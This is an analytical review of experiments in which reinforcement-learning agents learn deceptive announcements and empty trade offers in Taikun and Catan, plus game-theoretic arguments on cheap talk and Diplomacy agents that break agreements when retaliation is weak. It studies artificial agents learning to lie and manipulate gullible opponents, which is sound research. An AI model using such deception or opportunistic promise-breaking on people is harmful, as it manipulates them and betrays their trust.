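Instant loss produces the largest reversal. In the 2014 paper, the learner wins 36.1% of games, little more than the 32% a random player wins against the rational opponent. In the thesis, after about four times as much training, the learner has stopped making announcements and wins 49.7%, which is not significantly different from the baseline (p = 0.69).

The first result might suggest that announcements are harmful. But allowing them can't make the best available policy worse, because the learner can always stay silent. Let $\Pi$ be the policies without announcements, $\Pi^+$ the larger set that includes them, and $W$ the win rate against a given opponent. Then

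$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^+} W(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi} W(\pi)$$

Efstathiou and Lemon pointed out that a learner that never made announcements should match the baseline. A fully trained learner should therefore do at least as well as the baseline, as long as the opponent plays like the rational one until it hears an announcement. A result 13 points below the baseline mostly shows that the learner hadn't finished learning, and Efstathiou and Lemon expected more training to help.

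They also suggested that a good policy might lie once, at the start, and then play as in the main experiment. They estimated that this would win about 49% of games, which is the main experiment's 59% minus 10 points for detection. But the learner that won 59% made nearly eight announcements per game, and nobody has shown that a single announcement would work as well.

The opponent misses a single announcement nine times in ten, so to match the baseline the learner would have to win 55% of the games in which it escapes detection. With two announcements, the chance of escaping falls to 72% (again assuming equal steps), and the learner would have to win 69% of the remaining games. That is far more than it wins when talk carries no penalty, so two announcements would almost certainly not raise its win rate above the baseline. One announcement would do so only if it delivered more than half of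 the main experiment's benefit. The learner's silence in the longer run is close to what we would expect from these numbers.

The learner takes time to learn to stay silent because of how it explores. At the start of training, a fifth of its moves are random, and at least three in ten of those are announcements. That makes nearly one random announcement per 14-round game, and a single one can lose the game. A sensible trade can therefore look bad because of an unrelated announcement that followed it. Exploration falls to zero over the planned length of the run, so a shorter run also leaves less time to recover from misleading early results.

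Short training can also understate positive results. Efstathiou reports that the learner leads the ordinary gullible opponent by about 10 points after 350,000 training games and by 19 after 1.5 million. The lead was still growing well after the learner had learned that announcements were useful, so the 59.2% in the main experiment may not be its maximum either.

The comparison is also uneven because the learner that faced an end to trading practiced for 150,000 games, while the baseline learner practiced for 1.5 million. With equal practice, the benefit of announcements under that penalty might be larger than 1.4 points.

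Efstathiou also restricted the learner to one announcement per game while it was exploring. After 350,000 training games, this learner led the gullible opponent by 9.9 points, compared with 10.3 for an unrestricted one. It made most of its announcements in the opening rounds, when they had the most time to help it. Efstathiou presents the restriction as a safer way to learn when exposure could ruin a relationship. The idea is reasonable, but the opponent in this test couldn't detect deception, and the learner could still make several announcements per game after training.

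### Opponents that check words against actions

The opponents in the previous experiments count announcements without checking them. Vourliotakis, Efstathiou and Rieser (2014), in *Detecting Deception in Non-Cooperative Dialogue*, took a different approach, in which the opponent looks for contradictions. Efstathiou's thesis describes three versions:

- The simplest looks for a contradiction within a round, such as agreeing to give wheat after announcing a need for it.
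- A second version also compares an announcement with what the learner does in the next round, such as proposing to give wheat away.
- A third allows for the random change in stock between rounds, which might mean that the learner no longer needs what it asked for. It reduces the chance that the announcement still holds by a third.

The penalties are the same as before, and the learner uses its policy from the main experiment without further training. When the penalty is losing the game, the learner wins less often against all three opponents than against the ordinary gullible one. It also wins less often than the retrained learner did against the opponent that counts announcements. The second version is the hardest to beat, and the third is nearly as hard. When the penalty is an end to trading, however, the learner does much better against the opponents that check for contradictions than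 against the one that counts announcements.

These comparisons measure two different things. The learner had trained against the counting opponent, so those results show how well it could adapt. Its results against the opponents that check for contradictions show how fragile its policy was, because it had learned that policy against a different opponent. Efstathiou acknowledges that the results can't be compared directly, but still considers them a promising sign of how well the policy generalises.

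Retraining would probably help the learner a great deal, because Taikun offers an easy way to avoid contradictions. The opponent never asks for rock, so a learner that says "I really need rock" can't contradict itself by accepting a request for it, and the simplest version would never catch the learner.

The other two versions could catch the learner, because it often offers rock on its own turn. These offers make up 22% of its moves in the main experiment. Since they always fail, a retrained learner could pass instead and then repeatedly announce a need for rock without being caught. Announcing a need for wheat would be riskier, since the learner has good reason to trade wheat for rock.

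According to the paper's subtitle, a smarter adversary "cannot be fooled that easily". The experiment supports this for a learner that meets such an opponent for the first time. Because of the loophole, it may not hold for a learner that has practised against one.

### Honest and dishonest learners facing the same opponent

In all of the Taikun comparisons so far, the learner's moves and the opponent change together. Efstathiou and Lemon avoided this in their 2015 experiments with Catan, where players collect wheat, timber, rock, sheep and brick to build roads, settlements and cities. Their two-player version keeps only the trading. The learner starts with up to seven of each resource and wins if, within seven proposals, it has the 2 wheat and 3 rock needed for a city. The opponent has unlimited resources and no goal, and only answers yes or no. Winning means something different in Taikun,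 so the win percentages from the two games aren't comparable.

The opponent reacts to the learner's trade proposals, since there are no separate announcements. Its willingness to give each of the five resources starts at 20%. If the learner offers wheat for one rock, the opponent's willingness to give rock falls to 15% and its willingness to give wheat rises to 25%, while the other three stay the same. Offering a resource makes the opponent more willing to give it, so a learner that wants rock has a reason to offer rock.

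Three players faced this opponent. The honest learner may ask only for wheat and rock, which it needs, and may offer only what it has. The dishonest learner may ask for anything and offer resources it doesn't have. If the opponent accepts such an offer, the learner backs out without penalty. The third player follows a hand-written rule instead of learning. It offers resources it can spare and asks for wheat half the time and rock the other half.

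| Player | Available moves | Wins when moving at random | Wins in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 17 | – | 25.3% |
| Honest learner | 17 | 21.1% | 35.8% |
| Dishonest learner | 41 | 4.2% | 36.2% |

Each learner had 3 million training games and 20,000 test games. This comparison is better controlled than the one in Taikun because the opponent reacts to every player in the same way, and the two learners share an algorithm, a goal and a training length. They differ only in whether they may make false requests and empty offers. The learner that may do so won 0.4 percentage points more of its test games, or 80 more games in 20,000. If the two learners were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

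Efstathiou reports that the dishonest learner relied mainly on lies, asking for things it didn't need and offering things it didn't have. The opponent never held a broken promise against it, which favoured lying, but the honest learner did about as well.

This is weaker evidence that lying has no value. The dishonest learner can make every move that the honest one can, so its best policy must be at least as good as the honest learner's. But it starts from a much worse position and has more moves to explore, so it may not have reached that policy after 3 million games.

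The honest learner mostly offers wheat and rock, the two resources it needs, because this makes them easier to get back. Its requests are sincere and it has the goods it offers, but it gives the opponent the impression that it can spare them. This is arguably deceptive if deception is defined by the listener's beliefs. The comparison therefore isolates only the value of false requests and empty offers, because both learners could mislead the opponent in other ways.

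Ordinary trading skill probably explains some of the learners' lead of about 11 points over the hand-written player, though Efstathiou attributes the lead to manipulation. Against an opponent that accepts everything, a learner wins 96.8% of games, and about three-quarters of the time it asks for two resources in return for one. Both learners in the main comparison also came to favour these bargains, whereas the hand-written player chooses among reasonable proposals without learning which are better.

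A learner trained against an opponent with fixed willingness would be a better comparison, because it could learn to trade well but would have no reason to learn to manipulate. Its results against the opponent that reacts would show how much of the 11 points depends on influencing the opponent.

Learning the opponent's goals can also bring large gains. *Learning Better Trading Dialogue Policies by Inferring Opponent Preferences* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2016) studies learners that estimate these goals. In the thesis's version of these experiments, the opponent accepts or rejects trades according to a random building goal. A learner that tracks only its own stock wins 28.1% of games. One that also tracks which resources the opponent has accepted wins 44.2%, and one that tracks rejections as well wins 52.5%. When the opponent's supplies are limited, the same three learners win 15.4%, 19.1% and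 22.5%.

The honest and dishonest learners faced a different opponent, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But the gains do show that a learner can benefit from dialogue by finding out what its opponent wants, without changing the opponent's mind.

Training length again affects which learner looks best. Another version, which keeps a more detailed record of which resources the opponent would exchange for which, wins only 36.1% of its games after 250,000 training games. It needs 5 million training games to reach 52.4%, about what the simpler learner achieved after 250,000.

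### Moving the policies to four-player Catan

Efstathiou and Lemon, in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Negotiation Policies* (2016), tested the trained policies in a computer version of the full game, with four players. The policies choose only which trades to propose. An existing expert program, the "bot", makes all other decisions, including where to build and how to answer other players' offers. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games.

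The experiment compared the dishonest policy with a "goal-oriented" one, which had learned to trade with the opponent that accepts every offer, so it had no practice in manipulation. The policies played against ordinary bots, bots modified to react to the learner's proposals, and "Bayesian" agents, which propose trades based on records of 60 games between people. Each result comes from 10,000 games.

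| Learner's policy | Three opponents | Learner wins | Best opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-oriented | Ordinary bots | 32.7% | 22.9% |
| Dishonest | Manipulable bots | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| Dishonest | Manipulable bots that consider their building plan | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Dishonest | Manipulable bots that consider their plan and stock | 34.3% | 22.5% |
| Goal-oriented | Bayesian agents | 36.3% | 21.4% |
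| Dishonest | Bayesian agents | 35.8% | 22.0% |

Ordinary trading skill accounts for a large part of these results. Without any manipulation, the goal-oriented policy scores 32.7% against ordinary bots, nearly 8 points above the 25% mark. Efstathiou compares this score with the dishonest policy's three results against the manipulable bots. All three are significantly higher, by 1.5 to 3.7 points, and Efstathiou concludes that manipulation gives the learner an advantage.

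This comparison changes both the policy and the opponents, and the modification may simply have made the bots worse at trading. In the first version, a manipulable bot chooses its proposals by what it is willing to give and ignores what it would receive. When Efstathiou made the bots consider their building plans again, the learner's win rate fell by 2.1 points, more than half of the apparent advantage. Some of the remaining 1.5 points may come from manipulation, but testing this would require running the goal-oriented policy against the same modified bots.

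The Bayesian agents are a more interesting test because nobody programmed them to be manipulable. Efstathiou and Lemon suspected that the people in the recorded games were susceptible to manipulation and that the agents might have inherited this. The dishonest policy won almost 14 points more than the best Bayesian agent, a result they say "proved our hypothesis".

In Efstathiou's thesis, manipulation brought no gain against the Bayesian agents. The goal-oriented policy, which did not use manipulation, won slightly more games against them than the manipulative policy did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.45).

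Efstathiou replies that manipulation must be making up for the time it takes. The dishonest policy spends some of its turns on manipulation, which should slow it down, yet it does almost as well as the policy that heads straight for its goal. This could be right, but it depends on how much the lost turns hurt performance. The dishonest policy may have learned to trade well enough that they make little difference. Playing it against the ordinary bots, which don't react to manipulation, would give an estimate of the loss, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports that match.

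## Beating a gullible opponent compared with playing well

A policy can win more games against one opponent without being a better policy. Game theorists distinguish what a policy wins against a particular opponent from what it can guarantee against any opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, talk can increase what a policy wins against a particular opponent but not what it can guarantee.

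### Why a listener can always neutralise talk

Take a zero-sum game without talk, and write $u(\sigma,\tau)$ for the speaker's average score when the speaker uses strategy $\sigma$ and the listener uses $\tau$. Every finite game of this kind has a value $v$, which is both the most the speaker can guarantee and the least to which the listener can hold the speaker:

$$v = \max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) = \min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

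The listener therefore has a safe strategy $\tau^*$ that keeps the speaker's average at or below $v$. Suppose the speaker may also send messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked. The listener can ignore them and keep playing $\tau^*$. The messages change neither the position nor the legal moves, so the speaker still averages at most $v$. The speaker can also stay silent and play its own safe strategy, which still guarantees an average of at least $v$. So talk doesn't change the value of the game.

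The learner's extra wins don't contradict this, because the gullible opponent isn't playing $\tau^*$.

In the lecture slides *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) makes a related argument about equilibrium. If the message were informative, the listener's best response would raise its own score and lower the speaker's, so the speaker would do better with an uninformative message. In any equilibrium, therefore, the message carries no information and the listener ignores it. Crawford adds that deception is nevertheless common and succeeds, even in zero-sum games. The equilibrium argument assumes that players correctly anticipate each other's strategies, which real listeners often fail to do.

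### How well the argument fits Taikun

A game of Taikun either has one winner or ends in a draw. If a draw counts as half a win for each player, the two scores always add up to one and the argument applies. The published win rates count draws as zero, and the training rewards don't follow this scale exactly either. The mismatch is fairly small, since draws made up about 5% of games against the rational opponent and 1% against the gullible one. If draws count as half-wins, talk adds just under 8 points instead of 9.67.

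An announcement in Taikun also uses up the learner's turn. The argument still holds, because an announcement that the listener ignores is the same as a pass.

Taikun even has a simple safe strategy, which is never to trade. Every swap needs both players' consent, so either player can turn the game into pure chance by proposing no swaps and refusing all offers. Since both players can force this, the value of the game must equal the score when nobody trades. That score should be close to 50%, apart from any advantage in going first, because the players' goals mirror each other and they start with the same stock.

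By this standard, even the rational opponent makes mistakes. If draws count as half-wins, the learner scores about 52% against it, so the opponent would probably have done slightly better by refusing every trade. The gullible opponent makes larger mistakes of the same kind, which is why the learner scores nearly 60% against it.

A player that never trades isn't playing well in the ordinary sense. Nobody can cheat it, but it wins only about half its games against even the most foolish opponent. A good player would beat a fool more often than that without losing much to an expert.

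### When ignoring talk is a mistake

The listener in a zero-sum game loses nothing by ignoring the speaker, but this changes when the players share an interest. Suppose the speaker needs either wheat or rock, with equal probability, and the listener can hand over one of them. Both score a point if the listener chooses correctly. A listener that ignores the speaker is right half the time, while a listener that believes the speaker is right every time the speaker is honest. The speaker has no reason to lie, because it would lose the point too if the listener believed the lie.

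Most conversations fall between these extremes. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such cases in a 1982 paper, which Crawford summarises in the slides. In their model, the speaker knows something relevant to both players, whose preferences are similar but not identical. In every equilibrium, the speaker divides the possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

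For example, let the truth be a number $t$, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to choose a number as close to $t$ as possible, but the speaker wants the choice to be $t + 0.1$. The listener can't trust an exact report, because the speaker would exaggerate. But the speaker can credibly say whether $t$ is above or below 0.3. The listener then chooses the middle of that interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If $t$ is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants the choice to be 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If $t$ is lower, the speaker prefers 0.15, and if $t$ is higher, the speaker prefers 0.65, so the speaker never gains by naming the wrong interval.

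If the speaker wants the choice to be $t + b$, the dividing point is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

As $b$ rises to a quarter, the lower interval shrinks to nothing and the speaker can no longer say anything credible. As $b$ falls, the speaker can convey more, and three or more intervals eventually become possible. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages mean nothing and the listener rightly ignores them.

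It therefore makes sense for the rational opponent to ignore what it is told only because the other player is its rival. In the four-player version of Catan, two players can both gain from a trade at the expense of the other two, so a player that ignored everyone might miss useful offers. The safety guarantee is also weaker with four players. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that equilibrium strategies have less theoretical support outside two-player zero-sum games.

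### A best response can be easy to beat

Winning and playing safely can be very different in rock-paper-scissors. In the table, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

| Strategy | Against a player that always picks rock | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | −1 |
| All three equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | +0.67 | −0.33 |

Always picking paper is the best response to a player that always picks rock, and it wins every game. It also loses every game to scissors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy as

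$$\text{ex}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\,\bigl(v - u(\sigma,\tau)\bigr)$$

The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and an opponent who picks scissors always beats paper, so always picking paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Picking all three equally often has an exploitability of 0, but on average it wins nothing against an opponent who always picks rock.

Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern among poker programs. They modeled each of seven programs from how often it chose each action, typically over 5 million hands. They then computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of the game and played these best responses against all the programs. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player that always folds loses 750.

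The specialist trained on A60, a very weak program, won 2,170 from it but lost between 305 and 701 to every other opponent. A60 beat all six other specialists. A program close to equilibrium won only 93 from A60, but it lost to none of the seven. Averaged over all eight opponents, the near-equilibrium program won 56, while no specialist averaged more than 3. One specialist won 106 from its target, but even a specialist trained on a nearly identical program won only 75 from that target.

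The Taikun learner is a specialist of this kind. It played 1.5 million training games against a single set of rules, and nothing in its training penalised it for moves that a different opponent could exploit. It lost some of its advantage when Efstathiou tested its policy against opponents that checked its words against its actions, but those opponents weren't designed to beat it. Estimating its exploitability would require fixing its policy and training a new opponent against it.

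The learner can't see the swaps it is offered, which is probably a weakness. This does little harm against an opponent that never asks for rock, but an adversary could offer sheep for rock, and the learner would accept as readily as it would a good offer. Practice against the gullible opponent may have made this worse, because in the earlier runs the learner came to accept far more proposals from that opponent than from the rational one. Accepting more often was sensible with a generous opponent, but it gives an adversary more opportunities to exploit the learner.

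### Lying to a mixture of listeners

Equilibrium theory has trouble explaining why anyone lies to an enemy, since the enemy should ignore what they say. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) explains such lies by assuming that some players are only boundedly rational. His leading example is D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and invaded Normandy.

*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* includes a simplified D-Day game. The Allies gain 2 by attacking an undefended Calais and 1 by attacking an undefended Normandy, and they lose 1 by attacking whichever place the Germans defend. The Germans' payoffs are the negatives of these. In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais two-fifths of the time and the Germans defend it three-fifths of the time, which gives the Allies an average payoff of 0.2.

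Suppose the Allies always feint at Calais and attack Normandy. Germans who believe the feint defend Calais, and the Allies gain 1. Germans who see through it defend Normandy, and the Allies lose 1. Compared with the safe 0.2, the feint earns 0.8 more against a believer and 1.2 less against a sceptic, so it does better on average only if believers make up more than 60% of the opponents the Allies might face.

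A listener that always believes the opposite of a message is as predictable as one that always believes it, so seeing through a message takes more than assuming it is false. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, another of Crawford's examples, General Kongming lights fires along the road where he really is waiting. The fleeing Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught.

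In Crawford's model, players on both sides are either boundedly rational, following simple rules, or fully rational and aware that some players are not. In some cases, the model predicts that rational players exploit the boundedly rational ones without being fooled themselves. In others, rational players randomise, which protects even credulous players. A speaker can therefore have good reason to lie even if some listeners will recognise the lie, provided enough others believe it.

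The same arithmetic applies to Taikun. Suppose a talking policy gains $g$ points of win rate against credulous opponents and loses $c$ points against wary ones, compared with a policy that doesn't talk. If a share $q$ of opponents are credulous, talking pays when

$$qg - (1-q)c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > q^* = \frac{c}{g+c}$$

In the main experiment, $g$ was 9.67. Nobody has measured $c$, but if it were, say, 10 points, the break-even share would be $10/19.67$, or about 51%.

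| Points lost against wary opponents | Share of credulous opponents needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 67% |

Whether the learner gains from deceptive talk depends mostly on what the wary opponents do. If they only ignore announcements, the learner loses some turns and plays a trading policy suited to other opponents, which might do little harm. The learner could then gain from talk overall even if nine opponents in ten were wary. If wary opponents punish talk by winning outright, the learner would probably need most opponents to be gullible.

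The formula also assumes that the learner treats every opponent the same way. The Taikun learner lacks the memory to test an opponent, but a learner with a better memory could make one announcement, watch how the opponent's trading changed and continue only if the opponent seemed to believe it. That would reduce $c$ and therefore the break-even share.

### Opponents that learn from being deceived

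The share of credulous opponents may also fall over time, because believing lowers an opponent's win rate, by almost 6 percentage points in Taikun. To detect this difference from results alone, an opponent would need about 1,100 games in which it believes the talk and 1,100 in which it doesn't (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% threshold). A program could play that many games quickly, but a person would have to learn some other way, perhaps by noticing that a rival who claims to need wheat keeps giving it away.

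Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* Diplomacy, studied what happens when victims react to being deceived. Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate in each round and then move simultaneously. The researchers took agents that could already play without talking and let pairs of them make agreements about their next moves. Pairs could agree only not to attack each other in one version, and could agree on exact moves in the other.

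When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't, over 10,000 games. Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break their agreements. The more sophisticated of the two types of "deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its best move on that basis. These deviators won two to three times as often as the baseline negotiators, which never broke an agreement and always expected others to keep theirs. In this respect, the baseline negotiators resemble the gullible opponent.

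The researchers built two kinds of defensive agent. Both behave like baseline negotiators until a partner breaks an agreement, and then respond for the rest of the game:

- A binary negotiator stops making agreements with the deviator.
- A sanctioning agent also tries to hurt the deviator. It chooses moves that maximise its own estimated chance of winning minus the deviator's.

Binary negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning worked even better. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won much more often than deviators.

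The deviators in these tests broke agreements for even a slight advantage, which made them easy to punish. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tuned a deviator against six sanctioning agents. It keeps its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. The researchers searched for the thresholds that gave it the most wins.

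The tuned deviator honoured 99.8% of its agreements when pairs could agree only on peace, and 99.7% when they could agree on exact moves. In the peace version, it first broke an agreement at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53.1% of the games where it broke one. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point when an equal share would be one win in seven. The researchers played roughly 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds, and over that many games chance alone could move the ratio of the two win rates by two or three per cent.

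In Taikun, the learner stopped talking when announcements risked an instant loss, whereas the deviator in Diplomacy kept talking and became almost entirely honest. The difference probably comes from what the opponents punish. Taikun's opponents punish announcements whether or not they are true, so being honest doesn't protect the learner. In Diplomacy, sanctioning agents punish only broken agreements, so an agent that keeps its word can still use talk to coordinate with others.

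The opponents in this study still don't learn from one game to the next. They react to a broken agreement by fixed rules and start the next game with full trust. Punishing deviators also leaves the sanctioning agent somewhat worse off, so a learning agent might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, and suggest that repeated games between the same players could help sustain honesty.

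### Exploiting opponents at limited risk

The rock-paper-scissors table shows a compromise between always picking paper and choosing at random. A player that picks paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest keeps two-thirds of the possible winnings against the rock player but takes only a third of the maximum risk. A cruder compromise, playing "always paper" in two-thirds of games and choosing at random in the others, wins the same amount from the rock player but loses twice as much to scissors. It sometimes picks scissors, which loses to rock, so it must pick paper more often to win the same amount, and paper loses to scissors.

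Johanson and colleagues developed the restricted Nash response, a method for finding good compromises in larger games. It computes an equilibrium of an altered game in which the opponent follows a suspected strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. With $p = 0$ the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the suspected strategy. They proved that, for each result in between, no policy with the same limit on its losses wins more from the suspected strategy. In poker, they found that giving up a small part of the winnings could remove a large part of the risk.

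A stricter requirement is that exploiting an opponent should never reduce a player's expected result below the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation this way. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied it for repeated games in 2015, with methods that adjust how much a player may risk according to the history of the match. Roughly, a player can risk as much as it has gained from its opponent's mistakes. Nobody can compute the exact equilibrium of a very large game, so Jeary and Turrini instead guarantee the worst-case result of an approximate equilibrium.

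More recently, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) added a check before each change of strategy. The agent tracks how often the opponent takes each action and builds a model from the deviations it can confirm statistically. It then computes a restricted response, calculates exactly how much a perfect adversary could win against it, and plays it only if that amount is within a chosen budget. If the model is wrong, the agent may miss out on winnings, but its expected loss per hand stays within the budget, even against an adversary that knows its current strategy.

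In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, the agent gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for strong evidence before exploiting an opponent fully. Li and Huang also tested a cruder method that used the same model but mixed a full best response into safe play, much like the player that sometimes plays "always paper". Its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for the agent, which checked first. They audited 36,000 hands in three games, including some against adaptive opponents, and found no breach of the limit. The agent has to search the whole game for the perfect adversary's reply, so its method works only in small games. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had confirmed any weakness.

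A Taikun learner trained this way would still talk to gullible opponents, since an unpunished announcement takes at most one turn. But it would need to see the trades it was offered and be more careful about which ones it accepted.

### In defence of the gullible test

Efstathiou and Lemon's main experiment shows whether an agent can discover by trial and error that talk influences its listener, and use that influence to win. Testing the learner only against stronger opponents would not have shown this, because the listener has to be open to influence, and an opponent that plays the safe strategy is not.

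A best response is also a standard way to measure how weak a strategy is. One of the poker programs that Johanson and colleagues studied had previously lost at most 75 thousandths of a small bet per hand to any known strategy. Their specialist won 137 thousandths per hand from it. That finding is useful to someone who wants to repair the program, even though the specialist did poorly against other programs. Similarly, the learner's win rate against the gullible opponent shows how much a player can lose by believing a rival.

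Someone who wants to exploit credulous people may not need to play well in general either. If wary listeners merely ignore a lie, the liar loses little by telling it to everyone and gains from the few who believe it.

The defence is weaker if the claim is that the agent can find weaknesses in general, because Efstathiou and Lemon built this one into the opponent. Finding a weakness that nobody had planted would be stronger evidence. The Bayesian agents in four-player Catan were the closest to such a test, and against them the manipulative policy did no better than the one that simply pursued its goal.

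## Whether people respond like the gullible opponent

The gullible opponent withholds whatever the learner says it needs. Efstathiou ran two studies to test whether manipulation also works on people, one using Taikun and one using a trading game based on Catan. The manipulative learner didn't win more often than a learner that didn't manipulate in either study. Both studies were far too small to settle the question, but the players' questionnaire answers and other researchers' experiments give some idea of how people respond.

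### The Taikun study

Ten students each played six games on a computer, three against the learner with announcements from the main experiment and three against the learner without them, which had trained against the rational opponent. The two learners alternated, and the players didn't know which one they were facing or how many there were.

The learner with announcements won 15 of its 30 games, and the learner without them won 16. These figures apparently count draws as wins, since Efstathiou reports 31 wins each for the learners and the players in 60 games, two of them drawn. After every game, the players rated their opponent's difficulty from 1 to 10. Each learner's ratings totaled 157, or about 5.2 per game.

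Efstathiou gives two explanations for the lack of a difference. The first is luck, because random changes in stock often decide a game of Taikun. The second is that people soon stopped trading because they noticed they could win about half their games by doing nothing, which is Taikun's safe strategy.

Another ten students played Taikun in pairs, with real cards and dice, and were even more cautious. They often did nothing on their turns, and they traded less with each other than people did with the learners. When they did propose trades, they lied quite often and tried to work out what the other player needed. One said, "We both want *resource* by the sound of it" (Efstathiou left out the resource's name).

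Efstathiou also acknowledges that his test needed people to behave "in exactly the same gullible way" as the program. This is slightly too strict, since the learner would still have some advantage, though a smaller one, over people who were only somewhat gullible. But a smaller advantage takes more games to detect, and he had too few to detect even the full advantage.

### How many games the test needed

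Suppose that announcements raise the learner's win rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs roughly this many games with each learner:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

For the rise of 9.67 points in the main experiment, $n$ is about 410. Efstathiou had 30 games with each learner, which gave him about a 12% chance of detecting a rise that large. Even if all ten students had behaved exactly like the gullible opponent, the learner with announcements would have won fewer games than the other learner in about one such experiment in five.

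The result rules out very little, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of announcements runs from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 22. A gain of 22 points would be more than twice the gain against the gullible opponent.

The test becomes much harder if only some people are gullible. The table assumes that the gullible people respond exactly like the program and that announcements make no difference against everyone else.

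| Share of players who are gullible | Average gain from talk | Games needed with each learner |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7 points | 410 |
| Half | 4.8 points | 1,700 |
| A quarter | 2.4 points | 6,700 |
| A tenth | 1.0 point | 42,000 |

At three games per person with each learner, even the first row would take almost 140 people. (The calculation treats every game as independent, so the exact number would depend on how much players differ from one another.)

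### What the players believed

Efstathiou asked the ten players whether they had believed the announcements. Seven thought the learner sometimes lied, two thought it always lied, and only one was as trusting as the gullible program and thought the learner never lied.

They were mostly wrong to distrust the learner if it spoke to people as it had in the main experiment, where it almost always announced a resource it needed. The two players who thought it always lied would have been the most mistaken.

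None of the players worked out that the learners needed wheat and rock. Efstathiou takes this as a sign that the announcements misled them, but the players also failed against the learner that made no announcements. Three players usually answered wheat and sheep, which he attributes to false announcements about sheep. But the learner made these so rarely in the main experiment that it probably made none in 30 games, unless it behaved very differently with people. The opponent's own goal in Taikun is wheat and sheep, so these players may have assumed that the learner had the same goal.

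Seven players described the learner that made announcements as "confusing", and Efstathiou counts this as a success for the announcements. But a confused player may not believe the announcements and may refuse to trade, which would prevent the learner from gaining anything. Efstathiou cites earlier research in which an agent's rigid behaviour confused people and negotiations ended without a deal.

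Three of the six players who answered said the announcements had made them doubt their strategy. Efstathiou sees this as support for the gullible opponent's behaviour. It suggests that some people take a rival's stated needs seriously, but he doesn't report how many of the three then changed how they played, or whether they began withholding the resource the rival said it needed.

The players' accounts of what influenced whom may also be unreliable. The players could make announcements too, but these can't have affected the learner, which has no record of what its opponent says. Even so, two of the four players who commented on this thought that making announcements had helped them win.

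### The Catan study

For the second study, Efstathiou wanted less luck and more trading. The learner made all the proposals, and the person could only accept or refuse them. The learner tried to build cities, which take two wheat and three rock, while the person could build anything. Whoever had more points at the end won. He compared the dishonest policy with the goal-oriented one, as he had against the bots in full Catan.

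In a pilot with four people, most offers were refused. Efstathiou had told two of the four that the learner only wanted a city, so that they could recognise a request for anything but wheat or rock as a lie. These two responded by refusing to give it wheat and rock. Two people are very weak evidence, but this is the most direct sign in the thesis that people withhold what they know a rival needs. But they had learned what the learner needed from the experimenter, and might have been less ready to act on the rival's own word.

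Efstathiou stopped revealing the learner's goal after the pilot. He also lengthened each game from 14 rounds to 20, gave both sides a random starting stock and halved the points for a city, because players had been refusing trades in order to save for one.

In the main study, 20 students each played one session of four games against each policy. The policies won 29 of the 40 sessions, the students won 10, and one was a draw. The dishonest policy won 14 and the goal-oriented policy won 15. As in Taikun, manipulation brought no visible advantage, and the uncertainty is again large. The 95% interval for the difference in win rate runs from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 23.

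Efstathiou regards the 29 wins as strong evidence of skill, but the two sides played under different rules. In each round, the learner's stock of each resource could rise or fall by one at random, while the person's stock changed only through trades within a game. If the learner's stock couldn't fall below zero, these random changes would tend to increase it over 20 rounds. The learner sometimes built a city even when the person had refused every offer. Testing a version of the learner that never traded would have shown how many of the 29 wins came from luck.

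Efstathiou also sees signs of manipulation in which students lost. Of the 14 who suspected the dishonest policy of lying, 11 lost to it, compared with three of the six who suspected nothing. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Suspicion is also nearly the opposite of gullibility, and since the students answered after the session, losing may have made some of them suspicious. Efstathiou also notes that six of the eight students who accepted more trades from the dishonest policy than from the other one lost to it, but that rate (75%) is close to the rate for all 20 students (70%).

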